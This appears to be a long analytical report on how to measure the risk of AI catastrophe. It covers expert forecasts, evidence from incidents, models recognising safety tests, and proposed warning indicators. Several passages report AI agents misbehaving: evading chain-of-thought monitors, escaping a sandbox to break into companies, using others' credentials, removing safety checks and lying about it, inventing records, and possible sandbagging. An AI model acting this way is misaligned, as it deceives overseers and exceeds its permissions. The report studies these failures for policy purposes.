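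"Business as usual" is also a pessimistic assumption, because in the past year companies have paused training and governments have begun to negotiate. LEAP's forecasters, by contrast, could assume whatever precautions they thought likely. With pragmatic mitigations, the largest Delphi figure falls to 12%, which is compatible with LEAP's forecast if the risks overlap almost completely.

In its summary of the study, MIT notes that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most risk-management frameworks. According to the paper, however, its percentages describe what experts believe and are not calibrated against real events. The label therefore doesn't apply to them as it would to an engineer's estimate that a dam will fail, based on records of other dams. The percentages are better evidence of which risks specialists fear most than of how likely a million deaths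 are.

### What do insiders think?

People at the leading companies sometimes give much higher odds than LEAP's experts. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that he personally thought the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade was above 10%. LEAP's median expert gives a 5% chance that a catastrophe will kill a tenth of humanity by 2050, even if AI progresses rapidly.

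The estimate is Hubinger's own, not Anthropic's, and he gave no calculation for it. Other insiders give no number. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that losing control of AI is "entirely possible if we do not act", which readers could take to mean anything from 1% to 50%.

Hubinger can see unreleased models and research that most forecasters can't, which is a good reason to take him seriously. But the insiders who post about doom are not a representative sample of their colleagues. In LEAP's early surveys, people from the AI industry did not differ systematically from economists, computer scientists and policy specialists in how much progress they expected. Those questions did not cover danger, and only 20 of the 76 industry panelists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. A confidential survey of safety researchers at these companies would be more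 informative than a few public posts.

### Are these probabilities any use?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They made this case in July 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, but AI has never caused anything like human extinction. Astronomers can combine physics with records of small asteroid impacts to estimate the odds of a huge one, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Forecasters are left with their own judgement, which people will trust only if the forecasters have been right before.

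Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even an excellent forecasting record is almost no evidence of accuracy on very rare events. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a figure below 1%, and so would overstate a one-in-a-million risk 10,000 times. A standard scoring method would still need about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better, because such rare events hardly affect the scores.

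They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring methods also give an unlimited penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, but only a tiny one for a figure that is slightly too high, so an unsure forecaster has reason to choose the upper end of the range.

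The results of a 2022 tournament support their complaint. The Forecasting Research Institute had AI experts and superforecasters spend months trying to persuade one another about threats to humanity, but few people changed their minds. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a graph.

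This is a strong argument against relying on estimates of extinction, and it applies almost as strongly to the difference between 0.08% and 1% for a global catastrophe by 2030. It is much weaker against the forecasts of major harm events. Blackouts, software failures and air crashes have happened many times, so forecasters have past cases to count. Errors in probabilities of this size also show up fairly quickly. If a forecaster gives a 16% chance to each of a hundred unrelated events whose true chance is 8%, about 8 will happen instead of the expected 16, a gap that would be hard to attribute to chance. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, where a record of success counts as evidence.

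An employee of the forecasting site Metaculus replied to them in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. The reply argues that putting a number on a belief makes people accountable because others can check who keeps getting AI progress right, which they can't do when someone only calls a disaster "possible".

Superforecasters and specialists in the 2022 tournament both expected much less progress in AI than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports on the 38 tournament questions that now have answers. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and specialists had given 24.6%.

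LEAP's panel has made the same mistake more recently. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that there were only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, two more than earlier models had solved combined. Mathematics may be a more striking case. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve one of the famous unsolved Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had produced a proof of one.

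If forecasters keep underestimating progress, the rapid row of the LEAP table deserves more weight than they would probably have given it. That would put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2030 nearer 1% than 0.08%, but it doesn't imply that the 1% is itself too low. In the 2022 tournament, people who did well on the short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about long-term risks than people who did badly. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple formula that predicts no change, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The record therefore suggests both that forecasters underestimate AI progress and that dramatic events are usually unlikely in any short period.

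Unreliable forecasts do not settle what governments should do. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI development, since restrictions take away people's freedom, and they set aside the reasons why forecasts might be too low. A reader of their essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either. The objection is fair, but it matters less for precautions with few drawbacks, which would be worthwhile whether the risk was 0.1% or 10% and which Narayanan and Kapoor also favour. It matters most for measures with large drawbacks, such as a long pause, where the decision depends on how likely a catastrophe is.

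### How much of the risk comes from racing?

No published survey appears to separate the risk caused by racing from other AI risk. The Delphi study comes closest, with its 16.6% for competitive dynamics. But competitive dynamics are a cause, while several of the study's other categories are harms that might result. If a rushed company released a model that criminals then used in a devastating cyberattack, an expert could count the attack under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Subtracting the 16.6% from a total therefore wouldn't show how safe the world would be without a race. The figure also comes from only the 68 experts who claimed to know about competitive dynamics, a small part of the panel.

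The experts' estimate for competitive dynamics falls by more than half if pragmatic mitigations are assumed, a larger proportional fall than for the other three risks in the table. The experts may think that racing is easier to control than the spread of dangerous capabilities. But Noetel and colleagues deliberately left the mitigations vague, so one expert may have imagined an agreement to slow down and another better testing with no slowdown.

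LEAP's scenario of rapid progress is only a stand-in for racing, because it describes what AI can do by 2030, not how carefully developers built it. Careful developers could make rapid progress after a scientific breakthrough, and reckless ones could race and still make slow progress if the research turned out to be difficult. The Forecasting Research Institute used the same kind of scenario to ask about the benefits of AI in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, where the forecasts include a ten-year jump in life expectancy.

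The panel put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2050 at 5% in the rapid scenario, but its answers don't show how much of that risk comes from haste. Haste adds one percentage point if careful developers who built the same AI on the same dates would still leave a 4% chance, and four points if they would leave only a 1% chance.

The panelists' written reasons support part of the complaint that AI is moving too fast. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress raises the risk because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. Rapid progress would have this effect even if developers skipped no tests.

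## Why do AI's early effects settle so little?

Each piece of early evidence about AI's dangers is weaker than it looks, because we could have seen it whether a rushed race is safe or dangerous. Nobody has reported a national catastrophe caused by AI in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and many people take that as a reason to doubt the warnings. Others take the July attack on Hugging Face as proof that the warnings are right.

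### Four calm years

Suppose AI catastrophes strike at random, at a constant average rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in four years is then e^(−4λ). By the usual 95% standard, statisticians rule out a rate only if it would make four years without a catastrophe less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−4λ) = 0.05 gives λ = ln 20 ÷ 4 = 2.996 ÷ 4, or about 0.75 a year. Four years without a catastrophe therefore can't rule out a rate that high, though they aren't evidence for it either.

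For any number of calm years, the highest rate that survives this test is about three divided by the number of years.

| Calm years | Highest rate not ruled out | Chance of a catastrophe in any one year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 a year | 53% |
| 10 | 0.30 a year | 26% |
| 30 | 0.10 a year | 10% |
| 300 | 0.01 a year | 1% |

The record is even less informative if the danger is growing. Suppose the expected number of catastrophes per year has doubled annually, from r in the first year to 8r in the fourth. The total over the four years is 15r, so the test rules out only values of r above about 0.2. The rate in the fifth year would be 16r, which could be as high as 3.2. Four calm years therefore can't exclude a 96% chance of a catastrophe in the fifth.

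The years since 2022 have passed without an AI-caused catastrophe, so anyone who predicted then that one would happen nearly every year has been wrong. But those years are weak evidence about lower rates. Someone who thought in 2022 that rates of 2% and 10% a year were equally likely should now put only 58% on the lower rate, up from 50%.

A catastrophe next year wouldn't settle much about the rate either. One event in five years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with anything from one catastrophe every 200 years to slightly more than one a year. It would be important evidence that a catastrophe can happen, but people would still disagree about how soon to expect another.

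### Is AI taking young people's jobs?

Even when something has clearly changed, it can be hard to tell whether AI caused the change. Employment is probably the best-measured of AI's possible effects on society, and economists still disagree about it.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. It finds no evidence of job losses across the whole economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

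The figure compares two groups, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown by 5%, a 19% gap would mean that employment in the exposed ones had fallen by about 15%. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown by 25%, the same gap would mean that employment in the exposed ones had grown slightly.

Google economists blamed interest rates for the gap when the Stanford team first reported it in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). This is plausible because a firm that has to save money usually stops hiring before it dismisses anyone, so young people suffer first even if AI has nothing to do with it. But the Federal Reserve began cutting rates in September 2024, and the gap has widened since. The widening fits AI better than interest rates, though hiring can take a long time to recover after rates fall. Economists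 at SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, note that other researchers have found similar effects in Britain. But Britain raised its interest rates at about the same time as the United States, so rates could explain those effects too.

Timing is another problem for the AI explanation. Employ America, an economic policy group, points out that only 3.7% of American firms reported using AI in September 2023, and that recent graduates had been losing ground for years before that. This is a good reason not to blame AI for what happened in 2022 and 2023, but it says little about 2026. The Stanford researchers partly accepted the argument in February, when they acknowledged that meaningful effects might have begun as late as 2024 and that other changes at the time of ChatGPT's release could explain the early divergence, according to ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?*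 (2026).

Other critics look at different groups of workers and firms. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* finds that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to do the exposed jobs. Something besides AI must be hurting young workers, although AI could be adding to it. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms by Ramp and Revelio Labs. Among the firms that invested most in AI, entry-level headcount grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted it. But firms that can afford a lot of AI may have been growing anyway, and they may be taking business from competitors who then hire fewer people.

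AI probably explains part of the gap by now, but nobody can say how much. Although the gap is nowhere near a national catastrophe, these economists have years of records and can compare exposed workers with similar people who are less exposed. After a cyberattack on a power grid, investigators would have one event and no comparison group, so they might find it even harder to say how much AI had contributed.

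### Much more code, slightly more software

AI can transform a task long before customers notice any difference. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used records of which AI tools each developer had. Autocomplete, which suggests the next piece of code, raised developers' coding activity by 40%. Adding interactive coding agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

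Finished products increased much less. Developers using the tools produced 50% more projects and 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. Demirer and colleagues also found a moderate rise in new apps across four app marketplaces, but no rise in total use.

They attribute the difference to human bottlenecks, which fits Narayanan's point that people still have to plan and check what AI writes. They estimate a low elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, of 0.25. At zero, extra AI would be useless without extra human effort.

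A standard formula with this elasticity shows why output barely moves:

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the amount of coding, H is the human work on everything else, and Y is finished software. All three start at 1, and the equal weights are illustrative. If coding rises by 180%, A becomes 2.8 but Y rises only to 1.24, and even unlimited coding would not raise Y above 1.26. If AI later increased the rest of the work by 180% too, Y would jump to 2.8. Output could therefore stay almost flat for years while AI gets better at coding, then rise quickly once AI can also do the other work, such as checking.

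Because bottlenecks can delay AI's effects, small effects so far are weak evidence of small effects later. Bottlenecks are also a reason not to infer large effects from an impressive test score. A model that writes attack software three times as fast won't necessarily help criminals do three times as much damage, because they still have to choose victims and collect the money. But criminals can skip most of the checking that slows honest companies, so their bottlenecks may disappear sooner.

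### Incidents that only the company sees

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained to work on a problem for a long time. During limited internal use, staff saw it fail in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

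Outsiders know about this only because OpenAI published it. Gemini broke into three companies in May, but Google didn't disclose this until a newspaper asked in September. Anyone counting public incidents that summer would have missed all three.

Under voluntary reporting, a company that publishes its failures also looks worse than one that hides them. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. But most of the law's categories of incident apply only after someone has been harmed, so a company can still keep many near misses private.

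Data on ordinary harm is thin as well. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws on advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report found that criminals' use of AI for scams and blackmail is well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe it is remains limited.

A rise in reported AI failures may not mean that AI is becoming more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people give agents a billion tasks in one year, one task in a million goes seriously wrong, and companies notice and report 10% of these 1,000 failures. The public hears of 100. The next year people give agents two billion tasks, but the agents are twice as reliable, so there are again 1,000 serious failures. If companies now report 40% of them, the public hears of 400. Reports have quadrupled although the agents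 are safer. Reports could also fall while agents grew less reliable, if companies became more secretive.

### Models that recognise tests

If real incidents are rare and poorly reported, testing models before release may provide better evidence, provided that models behave in tests roughly as they would in real use. That is becoming harder to assume because models increasingly recognise tests.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), by two OpenAI researchers, compares how six models respond to a warning or restriction in the middle of a long task, both in a safety test and at similar moments in real use. In 57% to 84% of test cases, the models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated, compared with 5% to 24% of cases in real use, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los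 evalúan* (2026, in Spanish).

All six models respected warnings in the test less often when they thought someone was watching, by 10 to 37 percentage points. This seems to be because they often misjudged what the test was for. Developers also test whether agents can resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. An agent that mistakes a genuine warning for such a trick will ignore it. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, and 23% when they thought it was about resisting injection.

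Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment, because those two percentages alone don't prove that the guess caused the behaviour. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose of the test shifted its performance substantially in opposite directions.

So a bad test result can exaggerate the danger. The comparison is limited because the researchers could match test cases to real ones only roughly and had only six models. Even so, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking them.

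More worryingly, a good result could mislead because a model deliberately did badly on a test of dangerous abilities, perhaps to improve its chances of release. Anthropic's 2026 risk report considers this possibility, known as "sandbagging". According to Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the report also says that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. If so, the percentages above are too low, since they count only cases in which a model wrote that it was being tested. The report warns that models might hide dangerous abilities, but it does not claim that Anthropic's models have done so.

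The problem appears to be growing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. Zvi concludes that similar scores from one model to the next may mean the models' actual behavior is getting worse, because the tests exaggerate newer models' good behavior more. His suspicion is reasonable, but the six-model comparison shows that a test can also make a model look worse than it is.

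OpenAI tries to compensate by watching models in real use and by using large amounts of computing power to have other AI agents look for failures. It says these auditing agents found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. This search can prove that a failure is possible, but it can't show how common it is, because the auditors keep changing the situation until something goes wrong.

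Ordinary test runs can measure how often a model fails, but as with calm years, a clean record doesn't rule out rare failures. If a model behaves perfectly in 10,000 realistic runs, its true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. At a million similar tasks a day, that rate would mean about 300 failures daily.

A different problem with tests of ability is that they become too easy as models improve. The Jakarta Post reports that the UK AI Security Institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, and that an OpenAI model solved it the first time the Institute used it. When success rates jump from 0% to 100% between one model and the next, they don't show how close the older GPT-5.6 Sol came to succeeding, or how much harder a network the newer models could break into.

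### When precautions work

When a precaution works, it removes the best evidence that it was needed. In the 1990s, engineers realised that many computers stored only the last two digits of the year and might treat 2000 as 1900. American organisations spent roughly $100 billion preparing, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. Critics said the money was wasted and pointed to Italy, which had started late and also had little trouble. Defenders replied that Italy was using software that suppliers elsewhere had already repaired. Both arguments have some merit, and they show that a comparison with someone less prepared is more informative than the fact that little went wrong.

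Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. No known attack has followed, either because the safeguards worked or because novices could not have used the help anyway. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models points towards the second explanation, but it was too small to settle the matter.

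Waiting longer would not help much. If the chance of an attack in a given year were 10% without safeguards and 1% with them, a year with no attack would be 90% likely in the first case and 99% likely in the second. Such a year would hardly help observers tell the two cases apart, even though the safeguards would prevent nine in ten attacks.

This makes it easy for a company to claim that its caution averted a disaster, and for its critics to say the caution was only for show. Researchers can learn more by testing the same model with its safeguards switched off, or by studying what criminals do with downloadable models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

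### What near misses can tell us

Because disasters are rare, safety engineers also study near misses, events that could have caused great harm but did not. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and they found the mistake in time. The company that designed the reactor failed to warn other plants, though one of its engineers had urged it to. Eighteen months later, the same sequence of errors at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, melted part of the reactor's core.

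The near miss had shown exactly how an accident could happen, but it could not show how often to expect one. To estimate that, an analyst has to multiply the number of near misses per year by the chance that each would become a disaster. Ten near misses a year imply one disaster a decade if that chance is 1 in 100, but one in 10,000 years if it is 1 in 100,000. Nuclear regulators can estimate that chance because plants have tested their pumps and valves many thousands of times, but nobody has comparable records for AI agents.

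Like Davis-Besse, the July attack is useful because it showed what can go wrong: agents got out of a sandbox, shared what they had learned and broke into another company while their developer's monitoring was off. It does not show how many such attacks would occur before one shut down a hospital network. The 700 attacking agents also don't count as 700 near misses, because they worked together in a single test and exploited the same weaknesses.

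The number of small accidents can also be a poor measure of the risk of large ones. Before an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the company had taken its declining rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery was safe. But that rate mostly reflected slips and falls, which have different causes from explosions. The number of chatbot errors and hacked booking sites, whether high or low, could be an equally poor guide to the danger to a power grid.

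### Acting before the proof arrives

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

How long it makes sense to wait depends on what the precaution costs. For example, a measure that cost $500 million a year and halved the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe would be worth the money if that chance were above 1% a year. Showing from experience alone that the chance is lower would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, so a government that insisted on such proof would in effect be deciding never to act.

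A measure with the same benefit that cost $20 billion a year would be worthwhile only if the chance of a catastrophe were above 40% a year. If the danger were constant, six years without a catastrophe would be enough to rule out a chance that high. A government that waits can therefore learn something about whether very expensive precautions are worthwhile, but almost nothing about cheap ones.

Besides costing money, acting early can leave outdated rules in force. For example, a law might require every model to pass a particular safety test. The test could become useless once models learned to recognise it, but companies might keep paying for it because the law still required it. Legislators can limit this damage by giving such rules an expiry date and letting regulators replace the tests. They can also make waiting less dangerous by preparing emergency powers and backup systems, which would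 allow a faster response once the first convincing evidence appears.

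## Which measurements would show that a country is heading for serious harm?

A good indicator of danger from AI is something people can measure now that should differ between a dangerous course of events and a safe one. It should also change early enough to act on, be measured by someone independent, and be hard to game. Measurements of virus in sewage during the Covid-19 pandemic had these qualities. The level often rose days before hospitals filled up, the laboratories had no stake in the result, and nobody could lower it by discouraging people from getting tested.

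Many popular AI statistics fail the first of these tests. The number of people using AI, for example, would rise whether or not AI was safe. A reading that is equally likely on the dangerous course and the safe one is not evidence for either, however alarming it looks. If a reading is three times as likely on the dangerous course, someone who thought the two courses equally likely should raise their estimate of the chance of danger from 50% to 75%.

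The table applies this to seven indicators. The thresholds are this report's own proposals, and no law or company uses them. The readings in the last three rows are from 2024 and 2025, so they predate the current models.

| Indicator | Recent reading | More worrying | Less worrying | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (time horizon) | About a working week, doubling every 3.6 months | Doubles in under three months, for a year | No doubling for a year | Rises on safe and dangerous courses alike |
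| AI's part in AI research | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's in August; pace about 1.9 times the earlier rate | Whole 95% interval for the pace above 2, for a year | Pace below 1.3 while AI's share keeps rising | Companies hold the data |
| Share of planted misbehaviour that monitors catch | GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitors better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests | Below 90%, or falling for two models in a row | Above 99% for two models in a row | Models may recognise the test |
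| Unauthorised actions per million agent runs | 43 in Anthropic's security tests | Above 10 in ordinary use | Below 0.1 in ordinary use | Depends on what counts and who is looking |
| Dependence of essential services on one model | Three suppliers were 44% of the model providers that British financial firms named | One model runs over 30% of a service without a tested backup | No model runs over 10%, or every operator has a tested backup | Resellers can hide a shared model |
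| Time from discovery of a software flaw to repair | Median of 32 days for internet-facing equipment | Over 30 days | Under 5 days | A median hides the slowest hospitals |
| Safety testing before release | Under a week for some testers of one OpenAI model | Under 14 days with the final model | Over 60 days | Days don't measure quality |

### How long a task can AI finish?

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes to do what takes a person two hours. To estimate the horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length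 at which the curve crosses 50%.

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. In May METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it then had. Long tasks are also expensive to time. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

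*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version of METR's time-horizon test, published on 20 November, which has longer and more open-ended tasks. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), and this time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. But the models did much worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful (Newsroom America, 2026, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*).

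Progress on the older tasks had already been faster than expected. In April and May, the median expert on the LEAP panel forecast that the horizon at 80% success would reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

Progress on real work looks less dramatic. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data show real abilities falling further behind forecasts based on METR's chart.

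Whether he is right depends on the success rate chosen. Fitting a curve like METR's to OpenAI's figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. The 80% horizon, which Naam uses, rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. This is a rough calculation from two points per month, and OpenAI's staff may have given agents harder jobs as the models improved. But it suggests that agents are getting better at difficult tasks much faster than they are becoming reliable.

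Both numbers matter for national harm. An electricity company should not let an agent run a control room if it fails one time in five. A criminal who can make a thousand attempts may need only one to succeed, so even a 5% success rate on a long attack would be alarming. But a longer horizon also helps network defenders, so it is a poor measure of danger unless we also know how quickly they are repairing their systems.

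### Is research at AI companies speeding up?

Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR's November review found that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The interval includes 2, so the scores alone can't show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it has, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

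People who follow only public models would have missed most of this. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, finds that the best public score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's speed-up became clear only when METR added the company's unreleased models. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only 17% faster than Epoch AI's figure, so the two leading companies' own data show very different speed-ups.

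Outsiders can't resolve the difference. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026, in Spanish) reports that Anthropic removed from METR's public report most of the evidence METR considered most useful. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also said Anthropic's own public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Anthropic has a reasonable excuse for withholding the details, since they could help others go faster, but it could let a government body see them in confidence. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to track and report such figures.

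METR has also proposed the "expenditure horizon", a measure that should be harder to saturate than a pass-or-fail test. It is the budget at which an AI and a human researcher would produce the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the human is cheaper above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and the six AI models tested had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300. A horizon of millions of dollars would be strong evidence that AI could replace much of a company's research staff. METR has so far tried the measure on only one small problem, and none of the six models was from the newest generation.

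### Counting what agents do without permission

After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). That is about 43 per million runs, but with only six cases, the true rate in such tests could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 93 per million.

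The rate in the UK AI Security Institute's tests was 10 runs in 122, or 82,000 per million. That is almost two thousand times the other figure, but the two are not a fair comparison of Claude's behavior, because the Institute had allowed internet access and counted every kind of unsanctioned action, not only break-ins. A rate per million is therefore useful only if companies count the same actions under the same conditions. Neither figure describes ordinary use. A company could show that its rate in ordinary use was below 0.1 per million if it properly checked 30 million runs and found no case.

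A good result on a single test offers limited reassurance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test the company built after the Hugging Face attack to check whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, while Astra never did. But in October OpenAI said that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

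The number of violations that monitors catch is also a poor guide, because nobody knows how many they miss. Airports have dealt with this problem by sending undercover testers through security. In 2015, leaked results showed that American screeners had missed banned items in 67 of 70 attempts, which no count of confiscated items would have revealed. An outside team could test AI companies the same way, by secretly planting misbehaving agents among the real ones and counting how many the company's monitors catch.

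### Repairs, backups and testing time

Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in internet-facing equipment, and fully fixed only about 54% of them. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found that in 2023 attackers took an average of five days to exploit a flaw. The repair time was already worrying by the table's threshold before the 2026 models arrived.

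Repair time is probably the best of the seven indicators. It can worsen before anyone gets hurt, security firms can measure part of it from outside, and a country can improve it regardless of what AI companies do. Regulators should publish it separately for hospitals, water companies and power grids, since fast repairs at a bank don't protect a hospital that is slow to make them.

The figure for dependence on a few suppliers comes from a 2024 survey of financial firms by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. The survey covers only finance, and counting suppliers can understate dependence because a firm may use products from three suppliers that all run on the same underlying model. It would be more useful to ask each operator of an essential service which model it depends on and how long the service could run without that model, then test the answer by switching the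 model off.

Testing time is the only indicator in the table that bears directly on haste. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient, so fewer days may not mean less testing. A regulator could detect a rush if companies filed their planned testing schedules with it in advance. If a company repeatedly cut its schedule after a rival announced a release, that would be much better evidence of racing than a short schedule alone.

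### What would cybercrime losses show?

Money lost to criminals is a more direct measure of harm than any test score. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel to forecast the FBI's figure for later years if AI progress up to 2030 was slow or rapid. These are the median forecasts, with a continuation of the 2022–2025 growth rate for comparison.

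| | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |
| Growth continues at the 2022–2025 rate | $27 billion | $43 billion | $87 billion |

Suppose the 2026 figure is about $31 billion. Reported losses would have grown by almost half in a year, faster than in any of the previous three years. AI would be an obvious possible cause, but higher cryptocurrency prices could also have brought more investment scams, and victims might have become more willing to report. Investigators could look for AI's effect by comparing frauds that it makes much easier, such as those using cloned voices, with frauds that it barely helps.

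A figure as low as about $25 billion would suggest that better AI was not quickly leading to more successful crime, perhaps because banks were blocking more payments or criminals lacked people to move the money. That would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that many steps separate AI capability from harm. Slow AI progress could also explain the figure, but most of the more direct measures show fast progress.

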